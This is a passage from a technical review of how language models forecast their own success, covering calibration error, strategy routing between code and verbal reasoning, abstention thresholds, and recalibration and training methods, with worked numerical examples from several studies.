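Models that choose their own problems are an important exception. Suppose a model could solve nine out of 1,000 open conjectures and recognizes all nine, but also mistakes 8% of the others for promising ones. Its list would contain nine conjectures it can solve and about 79 it can't, so it would succeed on about 10% of them. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra chose its conjectures in a similar way, so fairly rare mistakes could have produced much of its overconfidence. Its forecasts might be less inflated for conjectures someone else chose.

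### Few cases in the end bins

A bin at the end of the scale can look badly calibrated simply because it contains few cases. If the true success rate is 90%, the standard error with ten cases is

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 10) ≈ 0.095

or about 9.5 percentage points. A perfectly calibrated bin of this size would show a success rate of 80% or lower about 26% of the time.

For the same number of cases, chance variation is greater in the middle of the scale than at the ends. With ten cases and a true rate of 50%, the observed rate has a standard error of about 16 points. The end bins are noisier only if they contain far fewer cases. Mei and colleagues found that the largest gap usually came from a bin with one or a few cases.

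Chance can't explain the gaps at the numbers models give most often, because each of those gaps is based on many answers. GPT-5.2 gave 95 for 42% of about 3,100 questions, so the standard error of its 85% accuracy on those questions is about one point. Chance matters more in the nearly empty bins lower on the scale.

### What could explain the curve for code and words?

Stein and colleagues' curve shows a fitted score, and fitting should remove much of the effect of default numbers, exaggeration and random error in the models' ratings. For example, the classifier learns to give noisy ratings less weight. Deviations in the final score are therefore more likely to have other causes.

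One possible cause of miscalibration at the ends of the scale is the shape of the logistic curve, which keeps rising toward 100% as the weighted sum of the ratings increases. The true share of problems that code wins might level off at 80%, for example, because luck still decides some results on problems that suit code well. A logistic curve that fitted the middle of the data would then be too high at the top.

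The classifier may also have learned from too few cases. If 24.8% of the problems set aside for fitting were discordant, the classifier had only about 290 discordant problems per model from which to estimate ten weights and a constant. Some of the weights would then partly reflect coincidences in those cases, which tends to make scores too extreme on new problems.

A few benchmarks could also dominate an end bin. GPT-4.1-mini's switch sent nearly all the time-arithmetic problems to code, although the model did better on them with step-by-step reasoning. If these problems received very high scores, they could have lowered the top bin's success rate. The deviation would then come from repeatedly misjudging one type of problem, and adding more problems like them would not remove it.

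Chance could plausibly explain the miscalibration at the ends only if the end bins were small. Gemini had about 1,160 discordant test problems. If 5% of them were in the top bin and the true rate there was 90%, the observed rate would have a standard error of about four points, so chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than eight points.

Unless the researchers rescaled the ratings before fitting, Gemini's most extreme scores may have been well short of 0% and 100%. For scores to range from 10% to 90%, the weighted sum has to change by 4.4. The paper's text lists items 5 and 6 as the most important for Gemini, and item 6 has a weight of only −0.21. Ten weights of about that size, applied to ratings between 0 and 1, could change the sum by only about 2.

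Separating these explanations would require each problem's ten ratings, final score and benchmark, along with the result of each strategy. The tests would differ:

| Possible cause | What would test it |
|---|---|
| Default numbers | Ask for the ratings on a different scale |
| Exaggerated log-odds | Plot the tenth rating without any fitting, and check whether halving its log-odds removes the gaps |
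| Random error in the ratings | Reword the rating prompt several times and average the ratings |
| Shape of the logistic curve | Fit a more flexible curve and test it on new problems |
| Too few problems for fitting | Fit the classifier again on a larger set |
| A few unusual benchmarks | Remove one benchmark at a time |
| Few cases in the end bins | Add test problems and report the number in each bin |

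The models ran at temperature zero, so repeating the same rating prompt would mostly produce the same ratings and would not be enough to measure random error. Running each strategy several times would show how many of the discordant results were due to luck.

### Probability, log-odds or cost?

Measured in percentage points, miscalibration is not consistently worst at the ends of the scale. Gemini 3 Pro's largest errors were near 100%, but DeepSeek R1 had large gaps between 70% and 80%, and the conjecture results show a large gap in every band.

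Log-odds make errors near the ends of the scale look much larger. When GPT-5.2 gives a confidence of 95% and is right 85% of the time, the stated odds are 3.4 times too high. With a confidence of 55% and an accuracy of 45%, the gap is still 10 points, but the odds are only 1.5 times too high. If a model states exactly 100% and is ever wrong, the error in log-odds is infinite. The larger errors at the ends are therefore partly a property of the scale, and in the conjecture results the error in log-odds does not always grow with the forecast.

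The harm from miscalibration depends on the decision. When a model chooses between code and words, its choice depends only on whether the comparative forecast is above or below 50%. If the forecast for code is 95% and the correct value is 80%, the model still chooses correctly. It chooses wrongly if the forecast is 55% and the correct value is 45%, but the loss is small because the two strategies are almost equally good. The deviations at the extremes of the switch's curve may therefore have reduced accuracy little or not at all.

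Calibration errors near 100% confidence can do much more harm when the decision is whether to rely on an answer. Suppose acting on a correct answer gains $1 and acting on a wrong one loses $9. Acting is then worthwhile only if the answer is more than 90% likely to be right. At a stated confidence of 95%, the expected gain is 50 cents, but at the 85% accuracy GPT-5.2 achieved, the expected loss is 50 cents.

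## What does miscalibration cost when a strategy must be chosen?

A badly calibrated forecast does harm only when it changes a decision. Equal overconfidence about two strategies doesn't affect the choice between them when they require the same resources, but it can when one requires more or when the model can decline to attempt the problem.

### The choice rule

Suppose a right answer is worth V and a wrong one is worth nothing. Running code costs k₁ and reasoning in words costs k₂. If code succeeds with probability c and words with probability t, the expected values are cV − k₁ and tV − k₂. Code is the better choice when

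c − t > (k₁ − k₂) / V

If two strategies cost the same to run, the better choice is the one with the higher success rate. If their costs differ, the choice also depends on how much higher that rate is. A comparative forecast doesn't give this difference by itself, because it estimates only r, the probability that the first strategy is the one that succeeds when exactly one does. The difference between the two success rates, c and t, is c − t = d(2r − 1), so it also depends on d, the probability that exactly one strategy succeeds.

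Suppose a right answer is worth $1, and solving a problem costs 17 cents with code and 2 cents in words. Code is worth using only if it raises the chance of a right answer by more than 15 percentage points.

| | Code | Words | Difference | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True success rates | 60% | 40% | 20 points | Code |
| Forecasts, both 30 points too high | 90% | 70% | 20 points | Code |
| Forecasts, both with odds six times too high | 90% | 80% | 10 points | Words |

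The overconfidence does no harm in the second row, but in the third it leads to the wrong choice, even though the comparative forecast implied by the two numbers is exactly right. The model chooses words, which earn 38 cents per problem on average, when code would earn 43, a loss of 5 cents per problem.

Overconfidence often shrinks the differences between a model's forecasts for different strategies, because forecasts near 100% have little room to vary. A model that forecasts about 95% for every strategy will always choose the one that uses the least compute.

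The loss from one wrong choice can't exceed V times the gap between the two forecast errors. In the third row, the errors are 30 and 40 points, so the loss is at most 10 cents. *Quality-Constrained Routing over a Fixed Pool of Quantized Mixture-of-Experts Instances* (2026) proves a looser limit of the same kind for choosing which copy of a model should answer a request. If every forecast is within ε of the truth, one choice loses at most 2ε times the weight placed on quality. For an answer worth $1 and forecasts within five points of the truth, this limit is 10 cents.

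*R2V Agent* (Hemadri, Mohammed and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler form of the rule to decide when a small model should hand one step of a task to a large model. It assumes the large model will always prevent a failure, so it only needs to forecast the small model's risk of failing. The system calls the large model when that risk exceeds the extra cost divided by the loss from a failure. This works only if the help is reliable, and the calculator was not reliable for Llama 3.2 3B.

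### The option of attempting nothing

The rule above assumes that the model has to attempt the problem. If it can decline, and a wrong answer costs L, a strategy with success rate p and running cost k is worth trying only when

p > (L + k) / (V + L)

Suppose a wrong answer costs $3 in the example above. Using code is then worthwhile only if its success rate is above 79%. A model that forecasts 90% for code and 70% for words still ranks the two correctly. Its forecast implies an average gain of 43 cents from using code, but if code's true success rate is 60%, the average result is a loss of 77 cents. The model should have declined, and a correct ranking doesn't help with that decision because it depends on the absolute success rate.

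Declining to answer can also inconvenience users, who may have to spend time finding the answer elsewhere. *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) includes this inconvenience in its threshold for answering. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores −9, scoring a declined question at −2 instead of 0 lowers the threshold from 90% to 70%.

Their benchmark has 15,000 questions, half of which a model should decline because they lack information or rest on a false premise. Language models compared the questions to estimate how much harm a wrong answer would do. GPT-5.6 Sol correctly answered 75% of the answerable questions, and Gemini 3.6 Flash answered 62%. But Gemini declined 92% of the questions it should have declined, while GPT declined 62%. Gemini scored 0.82 and GPT 0.73 on a scale from 0 for the worst possible decisions to 1 for the best. The main comparison recorded only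 whether each model answered, so it can't show whether GPT misjudged its chances or was more willing to answer.

### Nine contracts

In the contract experiment by Barkan and colleagues, the model received nine contracts, one at a time. A correct Python program earned $1 and a faulty one cost $1. For each contract, the model stated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. If it accepted, it wrote the program and received the result. All earlier contracts, programs and results stayed in the prompt.

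The researchers drew the solvable contracts from tasks that every model had solved and the unsolvable ones from tasks that every model had failed. They used every possible sequence of nine solvable or unsolvable contracts, 2⁹ = 512 in total. Half of the contracts were therefore solvable, so accepting everything and declining everything both earned nothing on average. Perfect choices would have earned an average of 50 cents per contract.

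The Claude Sonnet models and GPT 4.5 learned to make much larger profits by the ninth contract. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half the time, which is the ideal rate. GPT 4.1 barely changed its forecasts or its acceptance rate, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Opus 4 did worse than all the Sonnet models, although it was larger. Every model's average forecast was still above 50% on the ninth contract.

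The models that earned more did so mainly by declining more contracts. Their ability to tell solvable contracts from unsolvable ones improved only slightly, and Sonnet 3.5's did not improve at all. The formula for profit shows how this is possible:

average profit per contract = ½ × (share of solvable contracts accepted − share of unsolvable contracts accepted)

Suppose a model forecasts 95% for four fifths of the solvable contracts and two fifths of the unsolvable ones, and 75% for all the rest. Its AUROC is 0.70, but every forecast is above 50%, so it accepts every contract and earns nothing. Lowering every forecast by 30 points leaves the AUROC at 0.70, but the model then accepts only the first group and earns 20 cents per contract. The original forecasts contained the same information about which contracts to accept, but overconfidence kept it from affecting the model's decisions.

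Raising the threshold for accepting has the same effect as lowering the forecasts, and the successful models did some of both.

The prompt encouraged this caution. It stated that some contracts were very hard, and that failing an accepted contract meant the model had been overconfident and should be "more judicious in the future". The experiment therefore shows which models could follow this advice, not whether they would have become more cautious after failures without it. The models also got no feedback on whether they would have succeeded at contracts they declined, so the feedback could reveal overconfidence but not excessive caution.

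### Did the models act on their forecasts?

Barkan and colleagues call the models' decisions approximately rational, given the forecasts. To test this, they grouped the decisions by how much money the model had and looked for a threshold in each group that separated accepted contracts from declined ones. The thresholds matched nearly all the decisions. They then used the thresholds to calculate how much each model seemed to value money. Every model chose as if it preferred more money to less and disliked risk.

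This is a fairly weak test of rationality because it requires a consistent threshold, but not the one that would earn the most. A model that accepts every contract passes perfectly, because any threshold below its lowest forecast fits its decisions. The models also wrote their decision right after their forecast in the same reply, which makes the two more likely to agree.

The apparent risk aversion could also be a learned correction for overconfidence. If a model's 80% forecasts come true only half the time, it should accept an even bet only when its forecast is above 80%, even if it is indifferent to risk. This analysis would count that correction as risk aversion.

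A stricter test is whether models change how confident they must be to answer when the stakes change. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, told models they would earn one point for a right answer, get nothing for declining, and lose points for a wrong answer. The penalty ranged from 0.1 to 100 points. When it is 100, a model should answer only if it is at least 99% sure. The models hardly ever declined, whatever the penalty. Telling them to use their confidence to decide made almost no difference.

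The researchers then used each model's stated confidence to decide for it whether to answer, applying the correct threshold. This separates the loss from ignoring a forecast from the loss due to a bad forecast. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, with penalties of 10 or more, Gemini 3 Flash's average score, adjusted for the size of the penalty, rose from −0.52 to −0.17, and GPT-5-nano's rose from −0.69 to just below zero. All ten models improved, so failing to act on their confidence had lowered their scores a lot. But all ten still scored below zero, the score for declining every question, because their confidence was too high.

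In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Gemma 27B declined to answer more often when the prompt stated a higher confidence threshold. But it gave its own confidence too little weight: a one-point increase in confidence offset only about a two-thirds-point increase in the threshold. Following a stated threshold may be easier for models than working one out from a penalty.

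### Forecasting every option

A system can forecast each option separately and apply the choice rule outside the model, so that it doesn't rely on the model's own decisions. *The Routing Plateau* (2026) describes most such systems as combining a predictor that scores each option's chance of success with a selector that picks the option with the highest score.

Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Route to Reason*, also predict cost. In their main experiment, they combined six open models with four strategies, making 24 options. The strategies were answering without special instructions, chain of thought, writing a program, and a terse chain of thought with at most five words per step. For each option, one small neural network predicts the chance of a correct answer and another predicts the length of the response. The system picks the option with the highest value of

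score = λ × predicted correctness − (1 − λ) × predicted length

This is the choice rule in another form, with (1 − λ) / λ as the weight on length relative to correctness. In the published examples, 1,000 tokens count as much as 2.5 percentage points of correctness. On one school math problem, the largest model, QwQ-32B, had a 99.1% predicted chance of answering correctly with chain of thought and a predicted length of 1,132 tokens. The smaller Qwen2.5-14B had 98.2% and 276 tokens. The extra 0.9 points didn't outweigh the extra 856 tokens, so the system chose the smaller model, which answered correctly.

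| Method | Accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Random option | 69.5% | 1,272 |
| Always QwQ-32B | 80.0% | 2,745 |
| Route to Reason | 82.5% | 1,091 |

The gain in accuracy came mostly from one of the four test sets, science and math questions from the MMLU benchmark, where the system scored 82.5% and QwQ-32B scored 71.8%. On the two harder sets of math and science problems, always using QwQ-32B was about three points more accurate than using the system. The baseline is also a fixed model rather than the best fixed pair of model and strategy, so much of the benefit may come from choosing the model.

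A second experiment comes closer to isolating the choice of strategy. It uses Qwen3-4B, which can answer with or without extended reasoning. Always reasoning gave 82.4% accuracy with 3,113 tokens, and never reasoning gave 73.4% with 592 tokens. Route to Reason reached 83.8% with 1,321 tokens.

Pan and colleagues report how often their predictor is right about whether an answer will be correct, but not whether its probabilities are calibrated. Calibration could matter a great deal because the 13 options they list for the school math problem all had forecasts between 91% and 99%. If one model's forecasts were two or three points too high compared with the others, the error could easily decide which option the system chose. *Strategy Executability in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) calibrates its predicted success rates before using them to rank strategies.

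### Running several strategies when unsure

A system that can't tell which strategy is best can run more than one. Qi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Plan Before Solving*, built a system called PRISM that does this for math problems. A small language model, trained on about 13,000 problems, divides a total of 100% among four strategies: reasoning in words, writing code, using tools, and combining several attempts. The system then follows three rules:

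- If the top strategy has at least 40% and leads the next by at least 8 points, run only that one.
- If it has at least 40% but a smaller lead, run the top two.
- If it has less than 40%, run all four and take the most common answer.

These percentages rate the strategies relative to one another and don't forecast success. The training targets combine correctness with the quality and efficiency of the reasoning, and they must add up to 100%. Four equally good strategies each get 25%, whether all of them would solve the problem or none would, so the system can't use the percentages to identify problems that aren't worth attempting.

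The second rule also seems to waste effort. When the two answers differ, PRISM breaks the tie in favor of the higher-rated strategy, so running the lower-rated one can't change the final answer.

PRISM was more accurate than any fixed strategy, on average over five sets of math problems:

| Model | Always words | Always code | Always tools | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 61.0% | 46.6% | 61.9% | 70.7% |
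| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 68.6% | 67.7% | 61.1% | 72.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 32.8% | 33.4% | 31.4% | 42.5% |

These gains are larger than the 0.9, 2.9 and 7.6 points that Qi and colleagues claim over the best single strategy. Those figures match the gains over the tool strategy alone when a problem counts as solved if any of five answers is right. By that measure, the gains over the best single strategy are 0.9, 0.7 and 5.7 points.

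Most of the improvement probably comes from voting rather than from choosing strategies well. With only the first rule enabled, Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 28.6% of a set of competition problems, well below the 41.4% it solved by always using tools. Accuracy rose to 46.2% only with all three rules.

The paper does not test calibration. It plots the top strategy's percentage on each set of problems and reports that this percentage was mostly between 0% and 20% on the competition problems. But if four percentages add up to 100%, the largest must be at least 25%. The plotted numbers must therefore be something other than the probabilities the paper describes, which makes it hard to know what the 40% threshold means.

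### Which extra effort pays off?

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Predict Failure Risk, But Struggle to Predict Which Collaboration Protocol*, measured what PRISM leaves unclear, the price of each additional success. They had GPT-OSS-120B attempt 4,181 competition math problems with four strategies of increasing cost. The last column, calculated from their results on 423 test problems, compares each strategy with the one above it:

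| Strategy | Solved | Average tokens | Extra tokens per extra problem solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| One direct attempt | 56.3% | 18,200 | – |
| Repeated self-correction | 78.5% | 47,600 | 132,000 |
| Planner, executor and reviewer | 84.9% | 401,900 | 5.5 million |
| Discussion among several agents | 88.9% | 622,100 | 5.5 million |

Under the choice rule, self-correction is worth using on every problem if a right answer is worth more than 132,000 tokens. Using either of the last two strategies on every problem is worthwhile only if a right answer is worth millions of tokens. Good forecasts could avoid most of this token use. A perfect chooser that always picked the successful strategy with the lowest token use would have solved 92.4% of the problems with an average of 101,100 tokens, although luck in single runs inflates that result.

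The model's confidence was not good enough to choose strategies reliably, because it helped predict when a direct attempt had failed but gave little information about which more compute-intensive strategy would succeed. After a direct attempt, the confidence score predicted whether the answer was wrong with an AUROC of 0.88 and an ECE of 0.085. The same score had an AUROC of 0.73 for predicting which problems the planner system would be the first to solve. Only 8.8% of problems were of this kind, so most of the problems it flagged would have been false alarms.

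A simple rule based on the model's confidence before answering also achieved little. It used the direct attempt when confidence was at least 70% and self-correction otherwise, and solved 78.0% of the problems with 45,000 tokens. Always using self-correction solved 78.5% with 47,600 tokens, so the rule used only about 5% fewer tokens and solved slightly fewer problems. Yang, Jiang and colleagues compare the rule favorably with asking the model to pick a strategy, which solved 73.8% with 71,300 tokens.

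### Choosing from past results

The systems above choose from a fixed list. Stein, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Experience-Guided Adaptation of Inference-Time Reasoning Strategies*, instead had a model write a new strategy for each problem, including the prompts, the tools and the order of steps. Their system, EGUR, keeps notes on which strategies worked on earlier problems. In its fullest version, it writes and runs five strategies for each problem, learns which gave the right answer, and updates its notes. Its expectations are only implicit in the strategies it writes, and it never outputs a probability, so its calibration can't be tested.

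With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, EGUR was more accurate on four of five tasks than a fixed strategy of repeatedly writing and running code. Its accuracy was 96% versus 80% on a counting task and 96% versus 77% on logic problems, but 59% versus 61% on competition math. EGUR's strategies also cost less to run on four of the five tasks, not counting the cost of updating the notes.

The results with two open models were much weaker. One did worse with EGUR than with the fixed strategy on all five tasks, and the other did worse on three. (The paper's tables seem to swap the two models' names.) Writing good strategies from notes may require a more capable model.

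Some of what EGUR learned with Claude is knowledge that a good forecast would need. It stopped using code for the counting task, where a single set of detailed instructions worked better and cost less. On word sorting, it learned to use code to sort a list and to reason in words to find a mistake in someone else's work. The models' ratings showed the same split between the altered alphabet and the transcript.

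EGUR also gets information that was withheld in the contract experiment, because it runs several strategies on the same problem and can compare which succeed and which fail. Writing five strategies per problem gave better results on most tasks than writing one, which suggests that these comparisons help. However, they take a lot of computation, and someone must supply the correct answer, or a way to check it, for every problem the system learns from.

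## Can the forecasts be made better calibrated?

If a model's forecasts are consistently too high, a record of past forecasts and results is enough to correct them. Making the forecasts better at separating successes from failures is harder, and training has only partly worked. Most corrections also adjust forecasts for one strategy at a time, so they help less with choosing between two strategies.

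### Correcting the numbers

Recalibration replaces each stated probability with one that fits past results. A standard method, Platt scaling, fits a logistic curve with two constants:

log-odds of corrected forecast = a + b × log-odds of stated forecast

Suppose a model's forecasts of 90% came true 60% of the time, and its forecasts of 50% came true a third of the time. The stated odds were 9 and 1, and the true odds were 1.5 and 0.5. The curve through both points has b = 0.5 and a = −0.69, so the corrected odds are half the square root of the stated odds.

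| Stated | 10% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected | 14% | 20% | 33% | 50% | 60% | 83% |

As long as b is positive, a higher stated forecast always becomes a higher corrected one, so the ranking of the problems and the AUROC stay the same. If the stated forecasts contain no information, the best-fitting b is zero and every corrected forecast equals the average success rate.

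One experiment in *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) came close to that extreme. Google's Gemma 4 31B gave confidences clustered near 90%, 95% and 100% on Tau2-Bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. The researchers fitted the curve on part of the data and applied it to the rest, in rotation. On a logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes heavily, the raw forecasts were 5.66 units worse than always stating the average success rate. The corrected forecasts were only 0.008 units better than always stating the average, making them about as useful as that single number. AUROC changed by only 0.01, which was possible only because each part of the data had a slightly different curve.

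A better ranking requires more information than one stated probability. In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) fit their correction to many features of an agent's whole run. Those features are available only after the run ends, so the correction can't guide the choice of a strategy beforehand. The ten ratings that Stein and colleagues combined are available before the attempt.

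### Asking for bugs

Changing the prompt can also lower forecasts, and it requires no record of past results. Kaddour and colleagues repeated their review of finished software patches with a prompt that told the model to look for problems, such as edge cases and gaps, before estimating the chance of success. One patch, which failed, added a single plausible line to a search function. The model's estimate fell from 85% with the standard prompt to 25% with the bug-finding prompt, which led it to find that a later function would still drop the new field.

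The new prompt reduced the ECE of all three models by 0.12 or 0.13. That could happen in two ways. The prompt might lower every forecast by about the same amount, which improves calibration whenever forecasts are too high but adds no information. Or it might lower the forecasts for bad patches more than those for good ones, which also improves the ranking. The researchers therefore compared the average drop on patches that passed the tests with the drop on patches that failed them:

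| Model | ECE, standard → bug-finding | Drop, good patches | Drop, bad patches | AUROC, standard → bug-finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.42 → 0.30 | 11 points | 12 points | 0.58 → 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.66 → 0.53 | 5 points | 18 points | 0.51 → 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.24 | 8 points | 16 points | 0.55 → 0.64 |

The drop was nearly uniform for GPT. It was larger on bad patches for Gemini and Claude, which suggests that the search for bugs found real evidence, but neither difference is statistically significant (p = 0.18 and 0.09).

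If the bug-finding prompt only lowers every forecast by the same amount, Platt scaling should calibrate the forecasts better and at lower cost. For GPT, scaling the standard forecasts reduced the ECE to 0.01, while the bug-finding prompt gave an ECE of 0.30 and raised the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52. But Kaddour and colleagues don't mention using separate tasks to fit the curve, so they may well have fitted and tested it on the same 100 tasks. A logistic curve normally matches the average outcome in the data it was fitted to, which makes a very low ECE easy to reach. On 100 new tasks, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster who said 35% every time would typically show an ECE of about 0.04 by chance. Scaling is probably still better than the prompt, since the gap is so large, but 0.01 is a best-case estimate of its ECE.

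The bug-finding prompt still didn't produce good forecasts. Its Brier scores were 0.31 for GPT, 0.51 for Gemini and 0.26 for Claude, each worse than the score from always forecasting that model's true success rate.

When only ranking matters, an overconfident forecast can be the better choice. The researchers also combined the estimates made before and after the work. Taking the higher of the two gave GPT and Claude their best AUROCs, 0.68 and 0.65, but also their worst ECEs, 0.44 and 0.46. A calibration curve could lower the ECEs without harming the ranking. Those AUROCs are partly luck, however, because there were 100 tasks and several combinations to pick from.

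### A reward for honest probabilities

Training can change the forecasts at their source. In ordinary reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, the model earns 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earns as much as a certainty. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model also state a confidence q after its answer, and subtracted the squared error of that confidence:

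reward = y − (q − y)²

where y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the answer has probability p of being right, the average reward is

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = p² − (q − p)²

The second term penalizes any gap between q and p, so the model does best by stating exactly p. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, stating 60% earns 0.36 on average, stating 90% earns 0.27 and stating 100% earns 0.20. The first term grows with p, so the model still gains from finding better answers.

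Both parts of the reward are necessary. If the model were rewarded only for calibration, it could get a perfect score by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating 0% confidence. The penalty must also be chosen so that the model can't gain by answering wrong on purpose. With the squared error, an answer that has probability p of being right, given with confidence p, earns p² on average, which is never less than the zero earned by a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence. With a logarithmic penalty, an answer with a 50% chance of being right and an honestly stated confidence earns 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, so the deliberately wrong answer would score higher.

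The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs, after deleting some of the necessary paragraphs. Compared with ordinary training, the new reward lowered the ECE from 0.37 to 0.03 and raised the AUROC from 0.50 to 0.69, while accuracy fell from 63.0% to 62.1%. In a separate run on math problems, the ECE fell from 0.26 to 0.10 with almost no change in accuracy. Prompting the ordinarily trained model to reason about its uncertainty lowered its ECE on HotpotQA only to 0.34.

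Much of that gain was available without retraining the model. A separate classifier, trained on the ordinary model's past results, reached an ECE of 0.07 on HotpotQA. On math it matched the ECE of the model trained with the new reward and ranked answers better, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67. The retrained model had a clearer advantage on six datasets it had not trained on, where its AUROC averaged 0.68 and the classifier's 0.58. But the retrained model's ECE on those datasets was 0.21, seven times the figure for familiar questions.

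### Training forecasts made before the answer

All of these confidence estimates are made after the model answers. For forecasts made beforehand, Pres and colleagues propose adding their calibration score, which compares the forecast with the success rate, to the usual training objective. They present this as a framework and ran no new experiments. They warn that a model can satisfy a consistency objective in useless ways, for example by failing every problem and forecasting 0%, so training must keep the ordinary reward for good answers.

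Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, trained two models of 7 and 30 billion parameters to state one probability before reasoning and another after answering. They trained the advance forecast to match the success rate over a group of attempts at the same question, and the later one to match whether that particular answer was right. The advance forecast was harder to train. This type of reinforcement learning compares attempts at the same question, which all share the same success rate. If the model states nearly the same forecast each time, it gets almost no signal about which forecast was better. The advance forecasts collapsed to a handful of values until the researchers began training with a stage that rewarded only those forecasts.

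The published scores are for the confidence after answering, so they don't show how good the advance forecasts became. The paper also includes a simpler method that trains only an advance forecast. With the 30-billion-parameter model, this method reached an ECE of 0.023 on math problems, nearly the best of any method, but its AUROC was 0.508, about chance. The model solved 83% of those problems and had in effect learned to forecast about that rate for every problem. On SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, it was right 5% of the time and its ECE was 0.76, so it must still have been forecasting about 80%. The smaller model ranked the math problems better, with an AUROC of 0.68.

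### An agent that predicts its own failure

*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* applies the same kind of reward to forecasts a model makes at each step of a long task about whether it will eventually succeed. Qwen2.5-7B had up to 30 steps per attempt in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. In each of 120 training rounds, it attempted four tasks six times each. At every step it earned 1 − (confidence − result)², where the result was the final outcome of the attempt, along with rewards for success and for the correct format.

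The main comparison is with the untrained model and with a model that had the same training without any reward for calibration. The last column gives the range over four variants of the calibration reward, all on 128 tasks the model had not trained on:

| | Untrained | No calibration reward | Calibration reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that succeeded | 20.1% | 18.8% | 18.9–20.3% |
| ECE, all steps | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.05–0.12 |
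| Brier score, all steps | 0.250 | 0.253 | 0.044–0.054 |
| AUROC, first three steps | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.74–0.79 |
| Success rate in the most confident tenth of early steps | 49% | 47% | 56–66% |

The model became much better calibrated and solved about as many tasks as before. Most of the improvement in the ECE and Brier score came from learning that success is rare. Failed attempts tend to be long, so only about 5% of steps came from successful attempts. Always forecasting that rate would give a Brier score of 0.044 to 0.054, the same range as the trained models. The last two rows are better evidence that the forecasts became more informative.

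Part of the remaining miscalibration came from the reward. Two variants included a small bonus for confidence near 50%, to keep the forecasts from collapsing to 0% or 100%. With plain squared error and this bonus, the expected reward for a step with a 5% chance of success is highest when the model states 18% confidence. The model trained this way stated 16% on average.

The model learned to recognize earlier which tasks it would fail. In one check before training, with randomness switched off, it forecast exactly 50% at the first step of all 64 tasks. The AUROC at the first step rose from 0.56 before training to between 0.64 and 0.70 after it. But the model got no better at telling a successful attempt from a failed attempt at the same task. That limits the training's value for choosing a strategy, because both strategies would be used on the same task, and recognizing that the task is hard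 only helps to decide whether to try it.

The evidence for transfer is thin. The researcher repeated the training in TextWorld, a set of text adventures. This tests the method in a second environment, but not whether a model trained in one environment can forecast in another. The success rate rose from 15% to 26%, and forecasts in the first few steps became slightly better at separating successful from failed attempts at the same task. A control without the calibration reward did about as well, so the reward may not be the cause. In WebShop, a simulated online store, the model succeeded in fewer than 2% of attempts, too few to judge. A 14-billion-parameter model trained in ALFWorld improved its AUROC by 0.03, which could be chance. Each variant had only one training run.

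### Does any of this improve the choice of strategy?

Passing the forecasts for both strategies through the same rising curve can't change which is higher. With the curve from the first example, forecasts of 90% for code and 80% for words become 60% and 50%, and code is still the choice. The constant a drops out of the comparison, just as equal overconfidence in log-odds does. The slope b shrinks the exaggerated difference between the two forecasts, so the comparative forecast for code falls from 69% to 60%. This drop matters if code costs more to run, and the lower absolute numbers matter if the model may decline the problem.

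Using a separate recalibration curve for each strategy can reverse the choice between them. If the model's forecasts for words were already accurate, its 80% forecast stays at 80%, well above the corrected 60% for code. Paganelli and colleagues achieved this kind of gain by recalibrating each model's forecasts separately. The advantage of Stein and colleagues' fitted classifier over GPT-4.1-mini's single raw rating may have been of the same kind.

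Fitting two curves requires results for both strategies, and ordinary records are biased. If a system runs code only on problems where code looked better, it has no code results for the other problems, where the same forecast may correspond to a different success rate. Running both strategies on a random sample of problems avoids this bias.

Training has not yet addressed the comparison between strategies. Damani and colleagues, Finlay and colleagues and the ALFWorld study all base the reward on the model's confidence in a single attempt, using whatever strategy the model happens to choose. The target that Pres and colleagues describe would extend naturally to two strategies. The model would attempt each problem repeatedly with code and then with words, and a separate forecast would be scored against each success rate. Doubling the attempts would take more compute, but the model would get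 feedback on the strategy it didn't prefer.

A model may also learn to choose a good strategy without forecasting whether it will work. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models that had learned only to reason forward solved nearly all the problems suited to forward reasoning and 60–65% of those suited to backward reasoning. The reverse held for models that had learned only to reason backward. At first, a model that had learned both strategies chose between them at random, but reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers quickly taught it to match the strategy to the problem.

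That worked on artificial problems with two clearly marked types, but on real math benchmarks the same kind of training can make a model stop choosing between strategies. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) followed Qwen2.5-Math models through training, using 144 samples per problem to estimate how often code and words each succeeded. The models ended up using words almost every time. Performance improved on average, and the change probably helped on the three benchmarks where words had been better at the start, but accuracy fell on the fourth, Minerva, where code had been better.

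### When the success rates change

As that shift also shows, any correction fitted to past results can go out of date when success rates change. Suppose a recalibration curve for code correctly lowers a 90% forecast to 60%, and a better interpreter or more chances to revise then raises the true success rate to 80%. If the model's forecast is still 90%, the curve will still lower it to 60%. A system that compares this with an accurate 70% forecast for reasoning in words will choose words and lose 10 percentage points of accuracy on such problems. An outdated correction can therefore be worse than none, since the uncorrected 90% would have led the system to choose code.

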